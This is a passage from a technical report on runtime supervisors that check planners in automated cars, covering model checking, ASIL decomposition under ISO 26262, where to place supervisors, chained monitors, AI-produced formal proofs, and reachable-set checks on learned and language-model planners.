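Because the supervisor has to be verified in place of the component, its own code must be correct. Pek, Koschi and Althoff's prototype has only a few thousand lines of code, which they consider few enough for model checking, a technique that explores every state a model of the software can reach. In *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (2019), Krook, Svensson and colleagues applied model checking to the supervisor of an experimental electric car at KTH, a technical university in Stockholm.

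The car had to drive itself from one car park to another. Its supervisor selects which planner's output the car should follow and does not evaluate individual trajectories. The car has one planner for car parks, another for roads, and a safe-stop planner that looks for a stopping place, preferably outside the traffic lanes. If GPS fails or one of the normal planners finds no path, the supervisor switches to the safe-stop planner. If the safe-stop planner also fails, the supervisor triggers emergency braking.

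Krook and colleagues designed the supervisor as a state machine, a diagram of modes and the conditions for moving between them, and generated its C++ code automatically. For the proof, they translated the diagram by hand into the language of a model checker called SPIN. They added simple models of the other components, which exchange messages without a common clock, and of the car's movement along its route. They then wrote seven requirements in temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). One of them was

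$$\Box\,(\text{SensorFailure} \rightarrow \Diamond\,(\text{SafeStop} \lor \text{EmergencyStop}))$$

One requirement was that the car eventually makes either a safe stop or an emergency stop after any sensor failure. Another was that the car never drives past the end of a path unless the next path is known. A third allowed emergency braking only if an error had occurred and the safe-stop planner had failed.

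SPIN proved all seven requirements in 247 seconds. The most demanding one, that the system never gets stuck except in a permitted final state, took 136 seconds and 127 million transitions between states. The researchers also had SPIN check a statement they wanted to be false, that the car never reaches its goal, and SPIN disproved it in 0.6 seconds. This ruled out the possibility that the other results described a car that could never complete a trip. The researchers then simulated a GPS failure while the real car was driving, and the car stopped beside the road as intended.

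Model checking worked here because engineers could write down what the supervisor should do, read its logic and explore all its states, which they cannot do for a pedestrian detector. Krook and colleagues point out that mistakes are still possible in the manual steps, and their published formula for the safe stop may contain one. Under the usual order of operations, a sensor failure satisfies the formula whether or not the safe-stop planner has found a trajectory. The version they gave to SPIN may have had the right brackets, but if it didn't, model checking would not have revealed the mistake, because it tests the supervisor only against the formula as written.

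The proof also assumes that the localisation software detects and reports GPS failures, that the controller stays within a fixed distance of its trajectory, and that the emergency brake always works. None of the seven requirements mentions obstacles. To avoid collisions, the real safe-stop planner compares stored trajectories with a grid of free and occupied space around the car, but the modelled planner only reports success or failure. If perception marks an occupied part of the grid as free, the car can hit something without violating any requirement that SPIN proved. Krook and colleagues leave the detection of hazardous situations to future research.

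Krook and colleagues' design does not guarantee a good fallback either. The safe-stop planner starts searching only after the failure, and if it finds nothing, the emergency brake will probably stop the car in a traffic lane. They suggest storing emergency manoeuvres in advance, which Pek and Althoff's rule requires.

### A grade D supervisor beside an ungraded planner

To sell such a car, a manufacturer has to fit the argument into ISO 26262. If the planner could cause a fatal collision, its safety requirement will probably have the highest grade, ASIL D, which a learned planner cannot meet for the reasons in the previous section. Engineers can get around this with ASIL decomposition, in which they replace one safety requirement with two redundant ones and assign them to independent parts of the system, which may then have lower grades.

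ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2011), the first edition of the standard, permits three ways of dividing an ASIL D requirement into two parts. Their grades can be C and A, B and B, or D and QM. QM stands for quality management and means that a company's ordinary quality processes may be enough. Only the division into D and QM is much use for a learned planner, since even grade A would call for some of the methods that do not work on it. The requirement that the car must not follow a colliding trajectory then becomes a grade D requirement for the supervisor to reject such trajectories and a QM requirement for the planner not to propose them.

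The conditions for decomposition closely resemble the premises of the induction. Each part must satisfy the original requirement by itself, so the manufacturer cannot excuse a weak supervisor because the planner is usually right. The element that switches between the two parts generally has to keep the original grade, because a faulty switch could let a rejected trajectory through. If engineers cannot make a system safe by switching it off, as with a moving driverless car, the manufacturer must also show that the independent parts will be available when needed. In this case, that means the car can always carry out its fallback.

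The two parts must also be sufficiently independent. Running the same software twice is generally not enough, because both copies contain the same mistakes. Engineers have to look for dependent failures, in which one cause disables both parts. For example, a faulty planner might overwrite the supervisor's memory. If engineers cannot show independence, both parts must meet the original grade. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) repeats this rule for automated driving. If the supervisor uses the same object list as the planner, the planner may not have to meet grade D, but the perception network that produces the list still does, because an error in it can defeat both parts.

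*ASIL Decomposition* (2013), written by people who helped develop the standard, reports that practitioners sometimes apply these rules in ways that are not fully consistent with their purpose. Decomposition deals with systematic failures, such as design mistakes, and does not relax the requirements for random hardware failures. Outside the car industry, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for arguing that a system is safe when a safety monitor guards a learned component. The report was for Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory.

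### Does the rule extend to performance limitations?

A planner trained on too few examples of motorcycles may pull out in front of one even though no part of it has malfunctioned. The induction covers this case just as it covers a programming mistake, because the supervisor rejects a trajectory based on where it leads, regardless of why the planner proposed it.

The approval argument is harder to extend to performance limitations, because ISO 26262 does not cover them. This is still true of the current edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), which ISO marked for revision in July 2024. A supervisor can have performance limitations of its own. Grade D means that engineers developed it with great care to meet its requirements, but the grade does not establish how far its lidar can detect objects in fog or how hard the car can brake on wet leaves. Separate computers and programming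 teams make faults more independent, but they do not help if the same fog blinds both channels. Decomposition can therefore support the claim that the supervisor does what its designers specified, but the manufacturer needs a further argument, of the kind ISO 21448 calls for, to show that the specification and the sensors are good enough for the road.

Törngren and colleagues faced the same difficulty in 2018 when they divided the work between their nominal channel and their supervisor channel. One part of the supervisor channel monitors the nominal channel and determines when to take over, and the other can drive the car to a safe stop. For monitoring, the supervisor receives the nominal channel's sensor status, list of nearby objects and planned trajectory.

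Internal safety constraints tell the supervisor to take over when something is wrong with the nominal channel or the vehicle. The sign may be an error message, or a growing distance between the car's intended and actual paths. But software this complex can fail without any internal sign, so Törngren and colleagues add external safety constraints, which describe acceptable traffic situations and rule out, for instance, driving too close to the car ahead. Since nobody can list every dangerous situation in advance, they also propose estimating the risk during driving:

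$$\hat{R}(m_t, \Delta t) < R_{\max}$$

Here m_t is the traffic situation as the car has observed it up to time t, R̂ is the estimated risk over the next Δt seconds, and R_max is the highest acceptable risk. This check is weaker than the induction requires, because a low estimate does not prove that a collision is impossible. When another driver causes the danger, the nominal channel should perform a safety manoeuvre first, and the supervisor takes over only if the nominal channel fails to do so.

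The table below shows which channel must detect and handle each kind of problem while the car is driving. "Open" marks the responsibilities that Törngren and colleagues left for further investigation.

| Source of danger | Nominal channel | Supervisor channel |
|---|---|---|
| Other road users and external events | Yes | No |
| Faults in the vehicle, such as its brakes or steering | Yes | No |
| Hardware and systematic faults in the nominal channel | Yes | Yes |
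| Hardware and systematic faults in the supervisor channel | Yes, if the supervisor's "live" signal stops | Yes |
| Faults with a common cause in both channels | No | No |
| Performance limitations of the nominal channel | Open | Open |
| Performance limitations of the supervisor channel | Open | Open |

The supervisor is responsible for the problems ISO 26262 was written for, but the typical problem of a learned component remains unassigned. Neither channel handles common-cause faults during driving, so engineers have to prevent them during development.

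Törngren and colleagues suggest giving the supervisor a function similar to today's automatic emergency braking, to handle objects that the nominal channel overlooks. Its perception could be simpler and more defensive, but it might then brake for objects that are not there. They also do not expect it to overcome all the nominal channel's limitations. They see more promise in restricting the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds and weather for which the system is designed. With fewer kinds of traffic situation to cover, safety constraints are easier to write and the supervisor can be simpler.

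## Where should the supervisor sit, and how much software should it span?

A supervisor takes its input at one point in the driving software and can stop an output at another. These two points are its placement, and the software between them is its span. The designer chooses both, and these choices determine what the proof in the previous section has to assume. If the supervisor reads the object list, the proof covers mistakes in planning but assumes that the list is right. If it reads raw camera images, the proof doesn't need that assumption, but somebody has to verify software that finds vans and pedestrians in images.

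### Four rules for placement

*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl, Eicher and colleagues, 2020) proposes four rules for choosing the two points. The team, from the Technical University of Munich and the testing company TÜV SÜD, wanted a grade D supervisor so that the planner beside it could remain ungraded. They tried the idea on a driverless race car.

The span should end soon after the component that needs supervising, so that the supervisor has to account for as little software as possible. If a planner's supervisor checks brake pressure and steering angle instead of the planned trajectory, its span also includes the controller, and it has to predict where each command will take the car.

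The span should also end at a bottleneck, a point that every output must pass through, because an output that takes another route would go unchecked. The bottleneck may be some way downstream of the component. The KTH car that Krook and colleagues verified had separate planners for roads, car parks and safe stops. A check directly after the road planner would miss the other two, so the earliest point that satisfies both rules is where the three outputs join. Stahl and colleagues cut the connection between planner and controller and insert the supervisor there for the same reason, since a monitor running in parallel could not block an output.

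The span should also begin close enough to the output that established methods can verify the supervisor. The supervisor has to judge whether an output is acceptable for a given input, so the more processing lies between the two, the more of the driving software's work the supervisor has to redo.

Finally, the span should not begin at an interface that only one implementation has. If a planner kept an internal list of scored candidate manoeuvres, reading it could save effort, but the carmaker would then need a new supervisor and a new proof whenever it changed to a different kind of planner.

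For the race car, these rules led to a span that starts between perception and planning and ends at the trajectory. Prediction falls within this span, so the supervisor cannot rely on the nominal channel's forecasts and must account for other cars' movements itself. This takes more computation, but a wrong forecast, like the one of the van pulling away, cannot affect the supervisor.

### Deriving the checks from the car's surroundings

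A well-placed supervisor can still check too few properties. Stahl and colleagues criticise earlier designs for concentrating on selected properties, such as collisions. A planned trajectory that avoids every obstacle can still require more grip than the tyres can provide.

To find the other criteria, they model the car and its surroundings as a set of parts, including the road, fixed objects and other road users, taken from a published classification of traffic scenes. They connect any two parts that can affect each other, physically or by passing information. For each connection to the car, engineers then consider what could go wrong and make driving unsafe. They can do this without knowing how the planner works.

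For a trajectory, the procedure gives six criteria:

1. The car has perceived all objects in the scene correctly.
2. The car does not cause a collision with a fixed object or another road user.
3. The trajectory matches the car's actual position.
4. The trajectory stays within the friction limit of the road.
5. The trajectory respects the car's own limits, such as its turning circle and braking power.
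6. The trajectory obeys the traffic rules or, in this case, the race rules.

Each criterion needs a measure that the supervisor can calculate. If engineers cannot find one, they have to revise the placement. A supervisor that receives only the object list cannot measure whether the list is complete, but Stahl and colleagues kept this placement and assumed that the list was correct. They relied on radio messages for the positions of other vehicles. This is reasonable on a race track, where every car can carry a transmitter, but it would miss pedestrians and fallen branches. They also assumed that the car's measured position was correct and that perception supplied the true friction limit, although they suggest always underestimating friction to be safe. Half of the six criteria therefore depend at least partly on software outside the supervisor's span.

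Stahl and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure cannot guarantee a complete list, and they rely on tests of the finished supervisor to make gaps unlikely. A gap is hard to notice because the supervisor still does everything on the list correctly. For example, if engineers thought of the road only as a surface with a certain amount of grip, their supervisor would check the friction limit on a flooded street but not the depth of the water.

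### Four placements compared

The table compares the span that Stahl and colleagues chose with three alternatives.

| Span | What the check must compute | Is there a specification? | What must already be correct | When it catches a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object list to trajectory | Where the car will be, where other road users could be, and whether the car can follow the path | Yes, in terms of distances, physical limits and formalised traffic rules | Object list, the car's position, road friction | Before the car begins the manoeuvre, but not at all if the object is missing from the list |
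| Sensor data to object list | Whether the list includes every relevant object and describes it correctly | Only a partial one, such as "no large obstacle is missing" | Sensors and their calibration | Before planning begins, but planning mistakes go through |
| Sensor data to trajectory | Whether the sensor readings show that the planned path is free | A partial one, in terms of free space | Sensors, the car's position, braking distance | Before the manoeuvre, if the sensors can see far enough |
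| Control commands only | Whether each command is within limits and fits the measured distance and speed | Yes, the controller's requirements | Perception, prediction and planning | When the car is about to brake or steer, or should already have done so |

Control commands are the easiest output to check, but a single command contains little information about danger. Turning the wheels by two degrees is right on a gentle bend but may be fatal beside a lorry. A trajectory describes the car's planned motion over the next few seconds, so a supervisor that checks it can reject a lane change while the car is still in its own lane. A supervisor that checks only commands may not detect the danger until the car is drifting towards the lorry.

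A supervisor can intervene too late to prevent a crash. The car in the earlier example needed 22.5 metres to stop from 15 m/s. If its brakes come on only 15 metres from the van, it is still travelling at about 8.7 m/s, or 31 km/h, when it hits. The automatic emergency braking in many ordinary cars typically uses radar to decide when braking has become essential, and Jackson and colleagues note that it may brake too late to prevent a collision.

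Checking the object list catches errors before the planner can act on them, but it is the hardest of these checks to specify because the list describes the whole scene, most of which does not matter. Missing a dustbin is serious if it stands in the lane but harmless if it stands on the pavement. A check that spans everything from the sensor data to the trajectory is simpler to specify here, because it can ignore the pavement and needs to establish only that the planned path is free.

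### What a wider span costs

A narrow span limits what even a perfect supervisor can achieve. If perception overlooks an obstacle in the car's path once in 10,000 hours of driving, a supervisor that relies on perception's object list cannot lower that rate. The carmaker has verified the supervisor by leaving learned perception in the trusted base.

Jackson and colleagues give the example of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for the distances a car must keep from others. A supervisor that applies these formulas using the car's full perception system can recognise many kinds of danger without braking needlessly, but that system is probably too complex to verify.

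Jackson and colleagues abandoned the idea of giving the supervisor simple perception of its own, because they concluded that such a supervisor would either miss hazards, brake needlessly or become too complex to verify. Instead, they have the nominal channel do the difficult work and submit evidence to the supervisor. For the car to continue in its lane, the nominal channel must supply selected lidar points, which the lidar signs electronically so that other software cannot fake them. The supervisor checks that the points cover the lane densely enough and that none is closer than the car's stopping distance. Any obstacle taller and wider than the gaps between points must then be beyond the stopping distance.

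On a one-tenth-scale car, the check took 32 lines of code and the software that prepared the evidence took 2,162. Only 98 of those 2,162 lines were written for the task, and the other 2,064 belong to two general-purpose libraries, so the difference in task-specific code is much smaller. But if the supervisor had filtered the lidar data itself, the trusted code would have included the libraries too, so leaving them out makes it substantially smaller.

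This check supports a weaker claim about safety. A tall, thin obstacle can fit between the points, and the check cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size. It also considers only one moment. Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the lane is clear for exactly its stopping distance of 22.5 metres, but just beyond that another car is approaching at the same speed. The supervisor approves, although the first car needs three seconds to stop and the other covers 45 metres in that time. Jackson and colleagues suggest adding the formulas of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but the supervisor would then need trustworthy evidence of other vehicles' speeds.

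### Does a chain of narrow supervisors cover the whole?

Carmakers could also divide the path from sensors to brakes among several supervisors, each with a span small enough to verify. In *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*, Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020) tested such a chain of monitors on a simulated emergency braking system.

A data monitor tracked the estimated relative speed of the most important object ahead and raised an alarm if the speed changed by more than 1 m/s between readings a tenth of a second apart. A functional monitor checked whether the braking controller responded to its inputs as designed. When the researchers falsified the relative speed at two moments, the data monitor detected both changes, but the functional monitor raised no alarm because the controller was responding correctly to false data. The researchers then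 prevented the controller from moving to its second, stronger stage of braking, and the simulated car crashed. Only the functional monitor raised an alarm, because the data were correct.

Gautham and colleagues conclude that each level needs its own monitor. In a real car, they would add one for the data network between the computers, where messages can arrive late. The monitors need little hardware. Monitoring one property used less than 2% of the logic on a small programmable chip, so a carmaker could fit dozens of them.

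More monitors catch more kinds of fault, but the experiment does not show that together they make the car safe. The data monitor would accept a false speed that drifts by 0.5 m/s per reading, even though the error would reach 5 m/s after one second. If perception never detected a pedestrian, there might be no jump in the data for this monitor to flag, and the functional monitor would report no fault because the controller's response would be correct for an empty road.

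A chain is safe only if each supervisor guarantees at least what the next one assumes. For a perception supervisor followed by a trajectory supervisor, engineers have to show

$$A_1 \Rightarrow G_1, \qquad G_1 \Rightarrow A_2, \qquad A_2 \Rightarrow G_2$$

Here A₁ is what the perception supervisor assumes about the sensors, and G₁ is what it guarantees about the object list. A₂ is what the trajectory supervisor assumes about that list, and G₂ is its guarantee that the trajectory is safe. Verifying the two supervisors separately does not establish that G₁ implies A₂, and the safety argument is likely to fail at this step. For example, the trajectory supervisor might assume that the list includes every object with the right position and speed, while the perception supervisor might guarantee only that it includes every obstacle wider than 30 centimetres within 40 metres.

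Engineers can sometimes close such a gap by assuming less, as Orzechowski and colleagues did for blind corners by treating every hidden area as if it might contain a vehicle. The trajectory supervisor could likewise assume that something is standing just beyond the 40 metres. The car would then have to stay below 20 m/s (72 km/h) to stop in time, and drive even slower if the object might be coming towards it. This assumption doesn't help with obstacles narrower than 30 centimetres, which could be anywhere.

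Small errors can also add up along the chain. Suppose the perception supervisor accepts position errors of up to 0.4 metres, the trajectory supervisor requires a clearance of 0.5 metres, and a third supervisor allows the car to stray 0.3 metres from its path. All three checks can pass while the car scrapes the van, because the position and path errors can total 0.7 metres, which is more than the required clearance. This is why Stahl and colleagues derive their safety requirements from the vehicle as a whole. If each module's developers set their own requirements, the car could be unsafe even when every module met them.

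### How small is small enough in 2026?

A span should be small enough to verify, but there is no fixed size limit, and the practical limit is changing quickly. In 2021, Jackson and colleagues illustrated how much work formal proof takes with seL4, an operating system kernel, which is the core program that manages a computer's memory and processor. Its roughly 10,000 lines of code needed about 200,000 lines of handwritten proof, which took 25 to 30 person-years. At that rate, a supervisor of 3,000 lines, roughly the size of the prototype by Pek and colleagues, would take seven to nine person-years to verify.

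Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem that produced machine-written proofs for 123 open-source software libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Anthropic's AI model Claude proved that, for any input below 64 megabytes, 239 test programs built from these libraries finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Nobody has to trust Claude for this because, as Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, a small proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the AI has to try again.

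The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. The new proofs show that programs do not crash, which is a much weaker property, because a supervisor could approve every trajectory without crashing. The new proofs also cover single-threaded programs on a modelled processor, while a supervisor has to exchange messages with other programs and deliver its answer on time. According to EconoTimes, the requirements came from existing tests, so the researchers did not have to work out what counts as a failure for each library.

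Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* concerns a more demanding property. AI translated 1,276 textbook statements from one proof language into another and proved the translations correct. This took about two person-days of human effort, compared with an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand. People had to define a correct translation only once because the same definition applied to every statement.

As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Metz likewise reports in *Cyber Defence* that somebody must define how an application should behave before an AI system can verify it.

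An experiment by Anthropic suggests how much a specification can help in finding bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes how researchers tested the model Claude Mythos 5 on software with 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program should follow. In one method, the model looked for bugs by trying to argue informally that the code was correct. It found eight when it had to infer the rules from the code, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rules.

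AI may get better at inferring the rules. When reviewing the code without being given the rules, Mythos 5 found 11 of the bugs and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15. But the programs in this test, such as databases and image decoders, are ordinary code that a programmer wrote for a purpose, which gives a careful reader something to infer the rules from. The weights of a pedestrian detector don't contain a definition of a pedestrian that a reader could use in the same way.

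Carmakers can therefore use a larger supervisor wherever they can state its task exactly. This probably includes the software that calculates where other vehicles could be, the emergency planner, and the software that passes messages between them. Size alone no longer rules out Törngren and colleagues' supervisor channel, which has its own planner.

The lidar filter on the one-tenth-scale car treats a point as snow if it has few other points near it. An AI system could probably now prove that the filter, including its libraries, removes exactly those points, which would have taken a lot of work in 2021. But it could not prove that every removed point was a snowflake, because a thin branch lying across the road can also produce points with few neighbours.

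## Can a supervisor check a learned planner?

The planner is probably the easiest learned component in a car to supervise, because its output is short and means the same thing whichever program produced it. Trajectory Supervisor's *Basics*, part of the documentation for the Munich race-car team's published code, describes a trajectory as a table with seven numbers in each row: the distance along the path, two coordinates, and the car's heading, curvature, speed and acceleration. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn, so sharper bends have higher curvature. A five-second trajectory with a row every quarter of a second has 21 rows, or 147 numbers, whereas a single camera image can contain more than a million.

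Engineers can check these numbers without defining good driving. Physics determines whether the tyres can hold the car on the path, and geometry determines whether the car touches a wall. The supervisor only has to detect a bad trajectory, not find a good one, much as Sha's small routine checks whether a list is sorted without sorting it.

Many learned planners choose a manoeuvre and leave the trajectory to other software. Hu, Chang and Wang (2025), in *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning*, report that developers mostly use learning for these higher-level decisions, with conventional methods underneath as a safety layer. If a network decides to change lanes and conventional software computes the path, a supervisor can check that path in the same way and can catch mistakes made by either the network or the conventional software.

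### Checks that involve no other traffic

A trajectory has to begin where the car is. The supervisor compares the first row with the car's measured position and heading:

$$\sqrt{(x_0-\hat{x})^2+(y_0-\hat{y})^2}\le \varepsilon_p, \qquad |\psi_0-\hat{\psi}|\le \varepsilon_\psi$$

Here x₀, y₀ and ψ₀ are the planned starting coordinates and heading, the symbols with hats are the measured values, and the two ε terms are the permitted errors. If a car is travelling at 15 m/s and a trajectory arrives 0.3 seconds late, the trajectory starts 4.5 metres behind the car. The Munich code can correct for a known delay by moving forward along the trajectory by that amount of time.

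The columns must also agree with one another. If two rows a tenth of a second apart have positions 1.5 metres apart, the speed column should contain about 15 m/s. A conventional planner calculates one column from another, but a network might output a gentle curvature alongside coordinates that describe a hairpin. Later checks would then assess a path the car will not drive. Trajectory Supervisor's *SupMod Integrity* lists consistency checks on distance, heading, curvature and acceleration.

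The next limits come from the car itself. Moller, Neher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving*, require

$$|\kappa(t)|\le \frac{\tan \delta_{\max}}{L}, \qquad -a_{\max}\le a(t)\le a_{\max}\cdot\min\left(1,\frac{v_{\text{switch}}}{v(t)}\right)$$

In the first condition, κ is the curvature, δ_max is the largest steering angle and L is the distance between the axles. A car with a steering limit of 35 degrees and axles 2.8 metres apart can reach a curvature of 0.25 per metre, so its tightest turn has a radius of 4 metres. The second condition limits acceleration a at speed v. Above the speed v_switch, the available acceleration falls as the car goes faster. If v_switch is 15 m/s, a car that can accelerate at 4 m/s² up to that speed can accelerate at only 2 m/s² at 30 m/s. Moller and colleagues also limit how quickly the curvature and heading may change, since a driver or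 a motor needs time to turn the wheel.

A trajectory can respect all these limits and still ask too much of the tyres, because braking and cornering use the same grip. Trajectory Supervisor's *SupMod Friction* describes a check based on the circle of forces, which in its simplest form is

$$a_{\text{lon}}^2+(v^2\kappa)^2\le(\mu g)^2$$

Here, a_lon is the acceleration along the path, v²κ is the sideways acceleration, μ is the friction coefficient of the road and g is 9.81 m/s². At 15 m/s in a bend with a radius of 40 metres, the sideways acceleration is 5.6 m/s². A dry road with μ = 0.8 allows 7.8 m/s² in total, which leaves about 5.5 m/s² for braking. An emergency trajectory that brakes at 6 m/s² would therefore be safe on a straight road but fail the check in this bend. On a wet road with μ = 0.5, the car cannot take this bend at 15 m/s.

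To check for fixed obstacles, the supervisor draws the car's outline at each point of the trajectory and looks for overlaps with walls, kerbs or occupied parts of the map. At 100 km/h, points a quarter of a second apart are almost 7 metres apart, so the outlines of a 4.7-metre car leave gaps of more than 2 metres, where the check could miss a bollard. The supervisor can close these gaps by interpolating between the points and drawing more outlines.

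The Munich code also applies a few other rules, such as a top speed and a ban on reversing, but Trajectory Supervisor's *SupMod Rules* calls them examples that users must extend. Trajectory Supervisor's *SupMod Safe End State* requires the trajectory to end at a standstill. A trajectory that stops in the middle of the racing line passes this check, as would one that stops in the left lane of a motorway. The code rejects a trajectory that fails any check.

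### The gap to the car ahead

The car ahead can brake at any moment, so a clear path may not stay clear. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua published in 2017, includes a formula for the smallest gap at which the car behind can still stop in time:

$$d_{\min}=\max\left(0,\; v_r\rho+\frac{1}{2}a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_r}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right)$$

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at a during its reaction time ρ and then brakes at b_r, while the front car brakes at b_f, the hardest braking the rule allows for.

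Suppose the rear car is travelling at 20 m/s and the front car at 15 m/s. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, then brakes at 6 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s². While reacting, the rear car covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s. It needs another 21²/12 = 36.75 metres to stop, for a total of 47 metres. The front car stops in 15²/16 = 14.06 metres, so the required gap is about 32.9 metres.

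Now suppose the front car is 30 metres ahead but perception reports 40. The supervisor accepts the trajectory because 40 is greater than 32.9. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops about 44 metres ahead of where the rear car was when the braking began. The rear car needs 47 metres to stop, so it hits the front car at about 5.9 m/s (21 km/h). Proving that the code implements the formula correctly would not have prevented the collision.

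Incorrect braking values are as dangerous here as they were for the car approaching the van on a wet road. If the rear car's tyres allow braking at only 4 m/s² instead of 6, the required gap grows to 51.3 metres.

Another driver can also shorten the gap by cutting in. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) simulates an automated car travelling at 20 m/s when another car, at 13.5 m/s, cuts in 15 metres ahead and brakes hard. With the figures used above, the formula would require a gap of 35.6 metres. The automated car has 0.15 seconds before it must start an evasive manoeuvre, and it escapes by swerving into the left lane. If that lane is blocked, the only escape route is the hard shoulder, and Pek recommends that the law allow automated cars to use it in such emergencies. A formula for the gap in a single lane cannot find these escape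 routes, so the supervisor needs a description of all the space that other road users might occupy.

### Everywhere other road users could go

A reachable set contains every position a road user could occupy at a given time. For example, a car travelling at 15 m/s might be able to brake at up to 8 m/s² and accelerate at up to 3 m/s². After one second, it would be between 11 and 16.5 metres further along the road, a range of 5.5 metres. After three seconds, it could have stopped after 14.1 metres or driven as far as 58.5 metres, a range of more than 44 metres. A real calculation also includes sideways movement and errors in the measured position and speed.

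The supervisor compares these sets with the area that its own car will cover. The trajectory passes if

$$E(t)\cap R_i(t)=\varnothing \quad \text{for every road user } i \text{ and every time } t \le T$$

E(t) is the area the car covers at time t, R_i(t) is the reachable set of road user i, and T is how far ahead the supervisor checks. The formula does not use predictions of road users' likely behavior. If a planner predicts that a cyclist will keep straight on, the check still covers the other movements the cyclist could make.

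Sets this large would make driving almost impossible. A car in the next lane could physically swerve across within a second or so, and a supervisor that allowed for this would reject every attempt to overtake. Trajectory Supervisor's *SupMod Rule Reach Sets* describes how the Munich code shrinks the sets. The code calculates where other cars could physically go, then works out which traffic rules currently apply and removes an area from the set for each one. When two race cars are partly side by side, for example, neither may force the other off the track, so the code removes a strip at least one car wide. It then checks whether the supervised car's path overlaps what remains. On public roads, a speed limit can also shrink the set. If the car in the earlier example may not exceed 60 km/h, its furthest position after three seconds drops from 58.5 metres to 49.5.

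To save computing time, the code determines which rules apply now and assumes they will keep applying. But a rule for cars that are side by side may stop applying a second later, when one has pulled ahead, and the strip the code removed would then be space that the other car can lawfully use. According to the documentation, a proper evaluation would update the rules along the way.

Removing illegal movements also limits the guarantee to legal safety. Althoff points out that no planner can prevent a rear-end collision in a traffic jam. The limit seems reasonable for such crashes but harder to accept for pedestrians. In Pek's definition of legal behaviour, a pedestrian may not step into the road in front of a passing car, so the prediction normally leaves this movement out. In one of the recordings from the Munich area, a man walks along the pavement looking at his phone, then crosses the road.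 The supervisor slowed the car in time because Pek had removed the rule for this pedestrian beforehand. Pek suggests that an additional predictive module could decide when to remove the rule. If that module were learned, the guarantee would again depend on a network, at least for pedestrians who break the rules.

### Learned planners under a reachability check

Pek tested the method on a planner trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and learns from rewards. Every 3.5 seconds the planner chose to keep its lane, move left or move right on a simulated three-lane motorway with about 50 other cars. The supervisor offered it only the actions in the set

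$$U_{\text{safe}}(t_k)=\{\alpha : x_\alpha(t)\in S(t) \text{ for all } t\in[t_k,t_{k+1}]\}$$

Here x_α(t) is the car's state if it takes action α, and S(t) is the set of states from which the car can stay safe indefinitely. The interval from t_k to t_{k+1} is the 3.5 seconds until the next decision.

Pek ran ten simulations of about eight minutes each. With the supervisor, the car never crashed and averaged 17.3 m/s, not far below its target of 19.5 m/s. Without it, the same planner crashed in nine of the ten, after 193 seconds on average and in one case after only 30. The comparison probably exaggerates how bad learned planners are. This planner was rewarded only for driving close to the target speed and trained with the supervisor in place, so it had little reason to learn to avoid other cars. The results are better evidence that the supervisor can protect a planner that has learned almost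 nothing about safety. The simulator supplied the positions and speeds of all the other cars, which a real car would have to get from perception.

*SanDRA* (2025) uses reachable sets to check the decisions of a large language model. The software combines a decision, such as "change to the left lane", with the traffic rules to form a logical condition. It then calculates which states the car can reach while meeting this condition and avoiding everywhere other road users might be. If the car has no such state at some point within the planning horizon, it cannot carry out the decision safely. *SanDRA* also uses the most likely movements of other road users to discard options that would break traffic rules. Safety depends on the check against everywhere they might be, so a wrong forecast of their likely movements may lead to a poor decision but should not lead to a collision.

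### What the caution costs

A supervisor that accounts for anything other road users might legally do will sometimes reject a trajectory that would have been safe. To see how often, Pek recorded four drives by a human driver in a BMW on a 17-kilometre route near Munich, during afternoon commuter traffic. The supervisor had no control over the car. Pek later replayed the data and computed the planned trajectory by holding the driver's current steering and acceleration constant for six seconds.

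In the 21-minute drive with the most interventions, the supervisor made 6,157 checks and rejected 101 trajectories, or 1.6%. Pek examined each rejection and considered 47 justified. In 26 of these the driver was too close to the car ahead, in 18 the measurements of the surroundings were too uncertain, and in three a pedestrian had stepped into the road. Of the 54 unnecessary rejections, 33 occurred because the software did not yet include right-of-way rules. For instance, it allowed for an oncoming car turning left across the BMW's path. The emergency planner's occasional failures caused another 14. The remaining seven occurred when one car turned into a car park outside the mapped area, where the software could no longer predict which way the car might drive.

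The supervisor made almost five checks a second, so the 101 rejections amount to far fewer separate braking manoeuvres. The longest would have slowed the automated car from 13.6 to 8.9 m/s in 1.75 seconds, in response to the car that had left the map. More complete rules and maps would remove most of these false alarms. The justified rejections are harder to deal with, because ordinary drivers follow more closely than the safe distance. If an automated car keeps the full distance, other drivers will move into the gap, and it will have to fall back each time.

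The supervisor could also start braking earlier and more gently, but this makes it more cautious. At 4 m/s² a car stops from 15 m/s in 3.75 seconds, and at 2 m/s² in 7.5 seconds. With the gentler fallback, the supervisor must predict twice as far into the future, and by then the reachable sets may cover most of the road. Orzechowski and colleagues chose 4 m/s² as a compromise.

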